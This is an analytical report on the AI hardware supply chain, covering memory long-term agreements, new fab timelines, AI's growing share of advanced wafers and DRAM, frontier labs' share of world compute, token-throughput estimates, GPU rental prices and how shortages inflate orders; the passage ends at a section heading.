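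The flash maker Sandisk has signed eight agreements worth at least $93.9 billion at their floor prices. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) says those prices are far below current market prices, and that the guaranteed sales equal about half of Sandisk's current annual revenue.

Buyers might also try to get out of their contracts. Fortune (2026) reports that customers who walk away from Micron's agreements lose their deposits. Deposits and other guarantees come to about 21% of the contracts' minimum value. If the market price fell to 40% below the contract floor, a customer would overpay by 40 cents per dollar of that minimum value by staying, but forfeit only 21 cents by leaving. Micron could sue for the rest, but it would be suing the few companies that buy most of its memory. It seems more likely that the two sides would agree on easier terms, as happened in earlier downturns. Nobody knows how firmly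 Micron would enforce these contracts, because prices have only risen since it signed them.

TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) argues that long-term agreements could make the cycle milder, since large buyers will depend less on spot prices. Bank of America has made a similar argument. Both are probably right that prices will fall more slowly. But a maker with 70% of its capacity under contract still depends on the open market for the other 30%, and a modest surplus has brought down memory prices before.

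### Who is building

TechInsights expects Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. They would have $1.3 trillion left after investment and other cash costs. In earlier booms, much smaller profits led memory makers to build too much capacity, often with borrowed money. Now they could pay for new fabs with a few months' profit, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for production lines and lithography machines at SK hynix, according to Epoch AI.

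So far Micron has been fairly restrained. *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that it plans capex of about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and more in the second. Micron expects revenue of $61.5 billion in the first quarter alone, so it is investing roughly a fifth of its sales, compared with about a third at TSMC. It also intends to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time. But most of the additional capex is for buildings, which take the longest to complete. Like TSMC, Micron can leave finished buildings empty until it wants the extra output.

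Chinese makers have the same incentive to expand and less reason to hold back for the sake of the big three. CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, went public in 2026 and earned 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of the year. Its gross margin in the second quarter was 87%, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). CXMT had 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter, slightly less than in the second, and Counterpoint expects it to lose more share as its rivals ship expensive HBM4.

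CXMT could still help AI companies without selling them any HBM. If it pushed down the price of ordinary DRAM, the other makers would earn more by using their wafers for HBM.

The known dates for new capacity fall mostly in 2027 and 2028:

| Maker | New capacity | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | First new fab in Idaho | First wafers in the second half of 2027, as planned in September 2025 |
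| Micron | HBM fab in Hiroshima, Japan | Meaningful output in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest |
| SK hynix | Expansions in Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea | Meaningful output in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest |
| Samsung | New DRAM fabs | Probably 2028, when Counterpoint expects the industry's main new fabs to start |
| CXMT | Expansion in China | Probably by late 2028, when most planned Chinese capacity is due |

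The Idaho date comes from Micron's remarks, and the Hiroshima and SK hynix dates come from Tom's Hardware. The entries for Samsung and CXMT are inferences from industry-wide estimates. If memory fabs take as long to ramp up as TSMC's, those that start in 2028 will reach full output in 2029 or 2030.

### When could supply overtake demand?

Micron expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and does not foresee supply catching up with demand. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung also expects the shortage to last until 2028. TechRadar has run headlines about a shortage that could last until 2030, and some of Micron's customers want guaranteed supply beyond 2030. The memory makers know their order books better than anyone, but they are also negotiating contracts for 2028, and customers who fear a long shortage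 will accept worse terms.

A small calculation shows why the dates vary so much. Suppose buyers want 10% more memory in 2026 than makers can supply at a normal price. Supply then grows by 20% in 2027 and by 30% a year from 2028, as new fabs open. These growth rates are invented, and the last two columns differ only in how fast demand grows.

| Year | Supply | Demand growing 25% a year | Demand growing 15% a year |
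|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| 2027 | 120 | 138 | 127 |
| 2028 | 156 | 172 | 145 |
| 2029 | 203 | 215 | 167 |
| 2030 | 264 | 269 | 192 |
| 2031 | 343 | 336 | 221 |

If demand grows 25% a year, the shortage lasts until 2030. If it grows 15% a year, supply overtakes demand in 2028 and exceeds it by about a fifth in 2029. Memory makers would have built the same fabs in both cases and would still see a shortage in 2027.

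Little new capacity can arrive before 2028, so a surplus before then would probably require a sharp drop in demand. From 2028 on, slower growth in demand could be enough to cause one.

Price forecasts for 2027 suggest a milder shortage than the makers' statements about supply do. At an event in Seoul on November 18, 2026, TrendForce predicted that prices of ordinary DRAM would rise by 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two quarters. At these rates, prices at the end of 2027 would be 8% to 31% higher than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027.

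Price rises can slow even if the shortage isn't easing, because price ceilings limit them without adding supply. TrendForce gives two reasons for the slowdown at the end of 2026: price ceilings in long-term agreements cover nearly half of the volumes bought, and phone and PC makers can hardly afford to pay more.

TrendForce's recent short-term forecasts have been decent. In July it forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise by 13% to 18% in the third quarter, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐* (2026). The average selling price rose by about 20%, partly because Samsung shipped more expensive HBM4. But predicting prices one quarter ahead is much easier than predicting a turning point. TechRadar notes that almost nobody in the supply chain expects prices to fall, but this is not very reassuring because forecasters badly missed the crash of 2001.

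### Cheap memory with and without demand

A fall in memory prices could be good or bad for AI compute, depending on the cause. If prices fall because new fabs have opened, makers will sell more bits. In the chip with $10,000 of components, a 50% fall in memory prices would save $3,150. More HBM would also let designers build more chips, provided TSMC had enough wafers and packaging capacity.

If memory prices fall because hyperscalers have cut their orders, AI chips get cheaper too, but fewer people want them. Additions of AI computing capacity could then stall or shrink even though memory is plentiful. Telling this apart from a price fall caused by growing supply requires shipment data as well as prices. Shipments rise as prices fall if supply has grown, but they stagnate or fall if orders have been cut, at least until low prices attract other buyers.

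Long-term agreements complicate both cases. After a glut, hyperscalers would have to keep paying at least the floor price for their contracted memory, in some cases until 2031, while buyers without contracts could pay the lower market price immediately. After a fall in demand, hyperscalers would still owe money for memory they no longer wanted. Some might keep buying AI chips to use it, but others would have less money left for processors.

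## How much growth is left in taking capacity from other buyers?

AI companies have been getting more chips each year than new fabs alone could provide, because they also take wafers and memory that used to go into phones and PCs. This reallocation has to end, since they can't take more than 100% of the output. On rough assumptions, AI's share of advanced processor wafers could reach 80% in 2028 or 2029.

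A similar shift is under way among AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world's total has grown, which they can do only until they use most of that total.

### How long a share can keep rising

The number of wafers that go to AI is total output multiplied by AI's share of it. Growth therefore has two parts:

growth in AI's wafers = growth in total output × growth in AI's share

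If total output grows 1.15-fold a year and AI's wafers grow 1.7-fold, the share has to grow 1.7 ÷ 1.15, or about 1.48-fold. The time until the share reaches some maximum is:

t = ln(maximum share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(AI growth factor ÷ total growth factor)

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025. At the growth rates above, AI would reach half of advanced wafer output in ln(0.5 ÷ 0.12) ÷ ln(1.7 ÷ 1.15), or about 3.7 years.

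Both growth rates are illustrative. The 1.15 is close to the 14% a year at which output of chips finer than 7 nanometers has grown in the past. The 1.7 is a little less than the 2.5-fold growth in new AI compute divided by the 1.4-fold yearly gain in compute per packaging wafer. Other rates give very different answers:

| Growth in AI's wafers | To 50%, total growing 1.15× | To 80%, total growing 1.15× | To 50%, total growing 1.3× | To 80%, total growing 1.3× |
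|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year | 5.4 years | 7.1 years | 10.0 years | 13.3 years |
| 1.7× a year | 3.7 years | 4.9 years | 5.3 years | 7.1 years |
| 2× a year | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 2.5× a year | 1.8 years | 2.4 years | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |

The exact maximum for AI's share of wafers matters much less than the growth rates. If AI's wafers grow 1.7-fold a year and the total grows 1.15-fold, raising the maximum from 80% to 90% delays the point at which AI reaches it by less than four months.

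The formula also assumes that AI's share rises at a steady pace and then stops abruptly. In practice, the last wafers would be the hardest to get, because the remaining buyers would be those who needed them most. Growth would probably start to slow well before AI's share reached its maximum.

Once AI's share of wafer output stops rising, its wafer supply can grow only as fast as total output. If compute per wafer keeps rising 1.4-fold a year, growth in new AI compute would slow sharply but not stall, dropping from about 2.4-fold a year to 1.6-fold, or to 1.8-fold if total output grew 1.3-fold.

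AI has little packaging capacity left to take from other buyers. It already uses about nine-tenths of CoWoS capacity, so taking the rest would add at most a ninth to its supply. The same would be true of HBM, except that memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to produce it. The room left for growth in memory therefore depends on AI's share of all DRAM capacity.

### Faster than the formula in 2026

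AI's share of advanced wafers seems to have risen faster in 2026 than the illustrative rates imply. In the third quarter, TSMC earned 33% of its wafer revenue from its 3-nanometer process, 28% from 5-nanometer and 8% from 2-nanometer, according to 黃's *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (2026). If AI products took just under 60% of the 3-nanometer output, as Chiam and colleagues expected, those chips alone accounted for about 28% of revenue from the three processes.

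That doesn't include Nvidia's Blackwell, which TSMC makes on a version of the 5-nanometer process. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026. If AI also took a quarter of 5-nanometer output, which is only a guess, its share would be about 38%.

AI would reach half of advanced output between spring 2027 and early 2028 if its share is 28% or 38% in the third quarter of 2026 and we assume the same growth rates as before. It would reach 80% between mid-2028 and spring 2029. If we start instead from the 12% share for wafers made around early 2025, AI would reach half in late 2028.

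The earlier dates are probably a bit too early, partly because they are based on more kinds of chips than Epoch AI's 12% figure. They are also based on revenue, which gives extra weight to the expensive 3-nanometer wafers that AI uses most.

There may soon be little 3-nanometer capacity left for AI to take from other buyers. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect AI to use 86% of 3-nanometer output in 2027, and taking the remaining 14% would increase AI's supply by only a sixth. But 86% looks high compared with another SemiAnalysis model, in which Nvidia uses more 3-nanometer wafers than Apple by the last quarter of 2027. If AI products took 86% over the whole year, Apple would have at most 14%, and Nvidia would almost certainly have passed it well before that quarter.

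AI designers will then need 2-nanometer wafers. AMD's MI400 already uses that process for its main computing dies. Phones use it too, partly because the 3-nanometer shortage is pushing phone makers to switch sooner. SemiAnalysis expects Apple to take 48% of 2-nanometer output, which would be the first time in a decade that Apple has not dominated a new process. So AI chips will compete with phones again at 2 nanometers, starting with a smaller share.

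### What phones and PCs have lost

IDC, a market research firm, expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, as Gangwar reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). Shipments would drop from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, the first annual total below a billion since 2012. PC shipments would fall by 13.9% and then 11.2%, to 227 million, the fewest since 2005. IDC mainly blames AI data centers, whose orders and supply agreements now tie up about half of DRAM and flash capacity.

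The size of the fall surprised IDC. In November 2025 it expected phone shipments to fall by only 0.9% in 2026, according to *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a compilation written by the AI model Claude and therefore a weak source. By August, IDC was forecasting a fall of 16.7%, in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). That forecast turned out too pessimistic. It had shipments falling 27.2% in the second half of the year, but they fell 22% in the third quarter, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

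Forecasts for 2027 are even further apart. Counterpoint expects global smartphone shipments to fall 6%, half the decline IDC expects, and then recover by 6% in 2028, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026).

Memory makers helped bring this about by choosing which customers to supply. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand of memory and drives. Counterpoint sees no sign that makers are devoting more capacity to phone memory, and expects phone memory prices to rise again in early 2027.

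Almost all the lost phones are cheap ones. Makers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). That drop of 353 million is larger than the expected drop of 314 million in the whole market, so shipments of phones above $200 would rise by about 5%. Some of that rise comes from cheap phones whose price has gone past $200.

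The drop in phone sales therefore adds little to the supply of AI processors, because the 3-nanometer chips go into expensive phones that are still selling, such as recent iPhones and those with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite. Chiam and colleagues calculated how many more AI chips could be made if TSMC took wafers from phones anyway. Phone chips accounted for 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2026. Moving 5% of them to AI would be enough for about 100,000 more Rubin chips, and moving 25% would be enough for about 700,000, provided that Nvidia could also get the memory and packaging. For comparison, Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025.

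The effect on memory is larger, but still modest. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free DRAM equal to about 7% of 2026 demand. IDC's forecasts imply that shipments will fall by 25% for phones and 23% for PCs between 2025 and 2027.

That 7% equals nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand in bits. But HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as standard DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect that ratio to approach four with HBM4. Memory makers could therefore meet only 20% to 27% of 2026 HBM demand by converting all the freed wafers. Even this is probably an overestimate, because cheap phones contain less memory than the average device.

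Some of the freed memory is also useless for AI. GeekRadar reports that TrendForce thinks LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, could start falling in price earlier in 2027 than it had expected, partly because phone makers are cutting production. If memory makers could easily switch their LPDDR4X production lines to memory for data centers, they would have less reason to accept lower prices.

Other consumer products arrive later or with less advanced chips, rather than in smaller numbers. Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* reports a warning from the research firm Omdia that new PC and phone processors could arrive late, cost more or stay on older manufacturing processes for longer. Omdia said Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Apple had already reserved most of TSMC's 2- and 3-nanometer output.

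### Apple and Nvidia at TSMC

For more than a decade, Apple was the only company that could pay in advance for new TSMC capacity on a large scale, but Nvidia can now do so too. Apple's purchase commitments to manufacturers grew from $8.7 billion in 2010 to $71 billion in 2022, according to SemiAnalysis.

Nvidia passed Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2025. It paid TSMC about $23.2 billion that year, more than twice as much as in 2024, while Apple paid about $20.5 billion, according to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Surpasses Apple as TSMC's Largest Revenue Contributor*. Apple's share of TSMC's revenue fell from 22% to 17%. Nvidia's share was more than 19%, as Zuhair noted in *NVIDIA Officially Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer*.

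Those revenue shares exaggerate Nvidia's use of wafers. Nvidia alone accounted for 19% of TSMC's revenue in a year when the four main AI chip designers together used about 12% of the advanced wafers. Nvidia's payments also cover packaging and testing, and it buys wafers for other products, such as gaming graphics cards.

Apple's share of TSMC's sales has fallen, but its own business there has not shrunk much. *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that analysts expected Apple to pay TSMC about $27 billion in 2026, and Nvidia $33 billion. For Apple, that would be about a third more than in 2025, though the 2025 figure comes from another source. Higher wafer prices explain some of the increase. Still, AI seems to have grown at TSMC mostly by taking new capacity, and much less by displacing Apple from existing capacity.

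Apple now has to compete for TSMC's capacity. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* reports that Apple no longer has a guaranteed place in TSMC's fabs. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC clearly favored AI customers in 2026. AI chips are larger and need more complex packaging, so each one earns TSMC more. The AI labs' commitments also let TSMC see demand several years ahead, while the phone market is hardly growing.

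AI chip designers also compete with each other for capacity. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2027 and Nvidia's share to shrink (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). The bank attributes the change to AI agents, which need extra processors. If those processors are ordinary CPUs, some packaging capacity will go to chips that AI data centers need but that don't count toward H100-equivalents.

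### Buyers who will not give way

Some buyers will pay almost any price for chips because chips make up a small share of their product's price. Suppose a $40,000 car contains $100 of memory and a $150 phone contains $20 of it. If memory prices rise fivefold, the car costs $400 more to build, or 1% of its price, and the car maker pays the increase. The phone costs $80 more to build, over half of its price, so the phone maker drops the model.

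The same reasoning applies to industrial machines, medical equipment and weapons. Omdia lists car and industrial electronics makers among the buyers competing with AI developers for memory and advanced packaging. But they need few of the most advanced processors, so they limit AI's share of memory more than its share of 3-nanometer wafers.

Makers of expensive phones are the buyers least likely to give up processor wafers. IDC expected iPhone shipments to fall by only 1.3% in 2026, and Android shipments to fall by 24.3%. In richer countries, many people pay for expensive phones in long, interest-free installments, so a higher price puts off fewer of them. Suppliers also give Apple priority, according to Counterpoint. Phone makers as a group can still afford to bid for wafers. IDC expects their revenue to rise by 1.9% in 2027 because the average phone will cost $682.

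Nobody knows exactly how large a share of capacity AI could take. The maximum may be 80% or 90% for advanced wafers, but the difference hardly changes when AI would reach it. For memory the maximum is probably lower, because so many kinds of products need memory. If AI already has half of all memory capacity, and its use grows 1.5-fold a year while supply grows 1.2-fold, its share would reach 80% in about two years. Both growth rates are hypothetical, but faster growth in AI's use would leave less time.

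### The frontier labs' share of AI compute

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI applied the same logic to the users of AI chips. He estimated that the five frontier labs with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller developers' models, openly available models, and systems that have little to do with chatbots, such as those that choose posts and ads on social media.

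A lab can therefore grow faster than world AI compute by renting chips that would have gone to someone else. In You's example, two labs together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total, unless the industry's capital spending speeds up a great deal.

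Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives an estimate and a 90% range for each lab. The last two columns below show these estimates as shares of the world's running compute, which was about 16 million or 12 million H100-equivalents, depending on the installation delay.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
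|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.1 million | – | 38% | 51% |

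So the "less than half" claim depends on how quickly data centers install their chips. The 51% is a little too high, because a longer delay would also mean OpenAI had fewer of the powerful Blackwell chips. The labs' own figures are also uncertain, and the five labs' total could be between about 5.2 and 7.5 million if the errors in those figures are independent.

OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable. The company disclosed that its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch converts this power into chips. It assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia's chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia's sales a little earlier, and divides the power by what each model draws. As a check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million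 H100-equivalents, close to the main estimate.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The estimate of its compute starts from a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its compute late in the year, or paid less for it by renting Amazon's and Google's chips. One large Amazon site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million for Anthropic is at least plausible.

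Google's and Meta's frontier AI compute is hard to define. Both companies own far more chips than their labs use, neither says exactly how it divides them, and it isn't clear which work should count as frontier AI. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Those chips may amount to another quarter of OpenAI's compute.

The September data suggest that the two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, may run out of capacity to take from other buyers sooner than in You's example. Their combined compute grew almost fivefold in a year, from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 2.9 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI compute tripled over the same year, so their share of it grew by about 64%, compared with 33% a year in the example. From a starting share of 18%, they would reach 80% around the end of 2028 if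 their share kept growing at 64% a year, or in early 2031 at 33%.

One year's growth is a poor basis for such a forecast, though, and even the estimate for that year is uncertain. Epoch AI's spending method gives OpenAI about 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, rather than 386,000. OpenAI's compute then grew 3.2-fold in 2025, barely faster than the world's AI compute.

Labs can also take compute from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal raised Anthropic's share without adding to the five labs' total.

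The labs' share also has a limit. Google and Meta earn most of their money from ads, so they are unlikely to rent out the chips they use to select those ads. American labs also can't count on using the Huawei chips in Chinese data centers. If two labs can't reach an 80% share, their growth will slow sooner.

The two shifts multiply. With the illustrative rates from this section, a leading lab's compute grows about 3.2-fold a year:

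| Source of growth | Factor per year |
|---|---|
| More advanced wafers in total | 1.15× |
| AI's rising share of those wafers | 1.48× |
| More compute per wafer | 1.4× |
| The leading labs' rising share of AI compute | 1.33× |
| All four together | 3.2× |

Without the rise in the two shares, only 1.6-fold growth is left. A lab could notice that either share has stopped rising years before world AI compute stalls.

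### If AI demand weakened

If AI companies ordered less, memory would be the easiest capacity to return to other buyers. According to Chiam and colleagues, ordinary DRAM is about as profitable as HBM under existing contracts, so DRAM makers have reason to move wafers away from HBM even now. Each wafer they moved would also yield more bits than it does as HBM, so phone and PC memory prices could fall quickly, although the long-term agreements would hold back some of the supply.

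Cheap phones would not return as soon as memory became cheap. As GeekRadar points out, a manufacturer would first have to order parts, commit to a production run and find retailers willing to stock the phones. Several contract manufacturers have cut capacity since the large Android brands reduced their orders, according to Counterpoint. Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026) reports that IDC's analysts also doubt PC sales would rebound even if demand for AI slowed.

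New fabs may not help consumers much either while AI demand stays strong. IDC expects shipments to grow by only 4% for PCs and 3.1% for phones in 2028, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026), because memory makers will offer much of their new capacity to AI and server customers first.

CoWoS lines have almost nobody to go back to, so lower AI orders would leave most of the spare capacity idle.

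TSMC's 3-nanometer lines fall somewhere in between. They can make phone and PC processors, including some that the shortage had kept on older processes. But designing a processor takes a year or more, and makers of expensive phones have lost few sales that they could win back.

Lost AI orders also become harder to replace as AI's share grows. If AI companies bought 60% of 3-nanometer output and cut their orders by a quarter, they would free 15% of the output. The other buyers, who had 40%, would have to take 38% more wafers to keep the lines full. If AI companies had 86%, the same cut would free over 21% of the output, and the others would have to take two and a half times as many wafers as before. TSMC would then be more likely to run those lines below capacity, or to cut prices until AI companies bought more chips.

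## Is demand for AI compute as strong as the orders suggest?

As AI takes a larger share of chip output, it matters more whether AI companies will use what they have ordered. AI compute was clearly scarce in 2026. Rents for AI chips rose, cloud companies sold out of capacity, and AI companies limited how much their customers could use. But a shortage gives buyers a reason to order more than they need, so orders probably overstate demand, though nobody has measured by how much.

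### How many tokens the chips could produce

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, May 2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could produce. It assumes that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, were running Kimi K2.6, a freely available model with a trillion internal numbers, or weights.

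A chip processes a request in two stages. First it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Then it generates the answer one token at a time, fetching the model's weights from memory again for each token. Software can overlap processing one user's prompt with generating another user's answer, so the total time is the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time.

Suppose B users share a rack of 72 GB200 chips, and each sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. In milliseconds, the times are roughly:

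arithmetic: 1.5 × B

memory: 869 + 0.5 × B

Fetching the weights a thousand times takes 869 milliseconds, whether the rack serves one user or hundreds. With 100 users, memory access takes 919 milliseconds in total, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, memory access and arithmetic each take about 1,300 milliseconds, and output reaches 667,000 tokens a second. Adding more users beyond that makes everyone wait longer without increasing output.

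Emberson and Sevilla compared their model with 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their theoretical calculating speed and 30% of their theoretical memory speed. That lowers the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack. The last column below adds the tokens that the chips would read.

| Prompt length | Tokens written per second, all racks | Tokens read and written per second |
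|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The number of tokens written falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, mostly because the chips have to read 16 times as much for each answer.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that AI agents typically send long prompts and now dominate the traffic on chips that serve customers. But an agent's successive requests repeat most of the same text, and a server can reuse its stored work on that text. Emberson and Sevilla treated each request as new, so their figure of 500 million is probably too low for agents.

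They expected this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, as companies installed more chips and the chips improved.

### Why the demand estimates are weak

Emberson and Sevilla estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. If supply starts at 6 billion tokens a second and grows 3.4-fold a year, demand overtakes it in less than five months on the high estimate and in about three years on the low one. The formula for the time in years is ln(6 ÷ initial demand in billions) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4).

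Both estimates are based on how much programmers use AI. About 14 million software engineers use it every day. The low estimate uses the average for Meta's staff, around a million output tokens each per day. The high estimate uses the $300 a day that Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend, which would buy 25 million output tokens at Kimi's prices.

The high estimate treats a spending limit as actual spending and applies it to every programmer who uses AI daily. Over a year of 250 working days, they would spend more than $1 trillion on tokens. The low estimate is more believable, but it too assumes that programmers everywhere work like the staff of a company that develops AI.

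The tenfold growth rate comes from counts of the tokens processed by Google and, in a separate count, by all providers together. Because the counts include only processed tokens, they can't show that demand exceeded what the chips could supply. If tokens grew tenfold while the capacity to run a model of fixed size grew 3.4-fold, providers must have switched to smaller models or used their chips more fully. The counts also include tokens that models read, so they rise when prompts get longer.

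Taken literally, the token counts even suggest a surplus of compute. All providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, including input tokens, while the chips in the table could handle 65 to 180 billion. Part of the gap is because the best models probably need more compute per token than Kimi. Research and development accounts for another part. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI compute, mentioned reports that AI companies use something like 60% of their compute for it. Companies also need enough chips for the busiest hours, and some of those chips are idle at night.

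### What renters pay

Rental prices are better evidence of scarcity than token counts. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the market had expected it to fall, because the newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked were sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

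In April 2026, the H100 was still cheaper to rent than it had been two years earlier. A one-year contract cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour, down from $2.50 to $3.10 in early 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Its composite index stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October to March, despite the shortage. Providers rarely change their posted prices for short rentals, so in a shortage their GPUs sell out long before the price rises.

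Rents for newer chips rose more. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that the spot price of a B200, the price for renting one immediately, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. Between May and November it rose much more slowly, by a further 28%, while the price of one-year contracts rose 22% and that of two-year contracts 14%, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The smaller rise for two-year contracts may mean that renters expect the shortage to ease.

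The exact level of rents is harder to establish. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the average completed H100 rental at smaller cloud companies cost $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Long-run comparisons can also mislead. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median posted rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But that group includes the B200, which hardly anyone could rent in October 2024, so much of the rise probably comes from new listings. Rent for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

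Rents rose partly because supply was limited. SemiAnalysis found that expensive memory had raised server prices so much that some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. Renters also refused to give back chips they had on flexible terms, and some divided up their clusters and sublet them. The price data doesn't distinguish chips in use from chips that renters keep just in case.

Usage limits are another sign of scarcity. In late March 2026, some of Anthropic's heaviest users reached their five-hour limits within 20 minutes. Anthropic had made limits run out faster at peak times, and it blocked some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while use of its coding agent was growing rapidly. But Heim notes that a subscriber who uses AI ten times more costs the provider roughly ten times more and still pays the same monthly fee.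 Many of these users might want far less if they paid for each token, so the limits may overstate demand at a price that covers the cost.

The largest users are paying for more compute as well as ordering it. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Some of the money comes from investors rather than customers.

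### How a shortage inflates orders

Orders tend to swing more than final demand, and the swings get larger at each step from the user back to the factory. Economists call this the bullwhip effect. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang analyzed it in 1997 and listed rationing as one of its four main causes. When suppliers fill only part of each order, buyers order more than they need, often from several suppliers at once.

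Suppose a cloud company needs 100 new chips in the first quarter and its needs grow 26% a quarter, or about 2.5-fold a year. In the second quarter, its suppliers can fill only half of each order. The company knows this and orders twice what it needs. It does the same in the third quarter, but by then the shortage is over and the full order arrives.

| Quarter | Chips needed | Chips ordered | Chips delivered | Left over |
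|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 | 252 | 126 | 0 |
| 3 | 158 | 316 | 316 | 158 |
| 4 | 199 | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| 5 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 |

Orders fall 87% in the fourth quarter even though the company's needs kept growing. Chip supply can't double in one quarter, so a real drop would be spread over more quarters.

Orders for AI chips pass through several companies before they reach TSMC. If an AI lab, the cloud company it rents from and Nvidia each add 10% for safety, TSMC receives orders for about a third more than the lab needs. SemiAnalysis also saw smaller cloud companies buying hardware early to avoid price increases, which made the shortage worse.

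Orders can fall even if nobody orders too much, because chips last for years and buyers only need to add to the ones they have. If the compute they need triples from 1 million chips to 3 million, they buy 2 million. If their needs grow by half the next year, to 4.5 million, they buy only 1.5 million, which is 25% fewer than the year before.

### Cisco in 2001 and Nvidia in 2022

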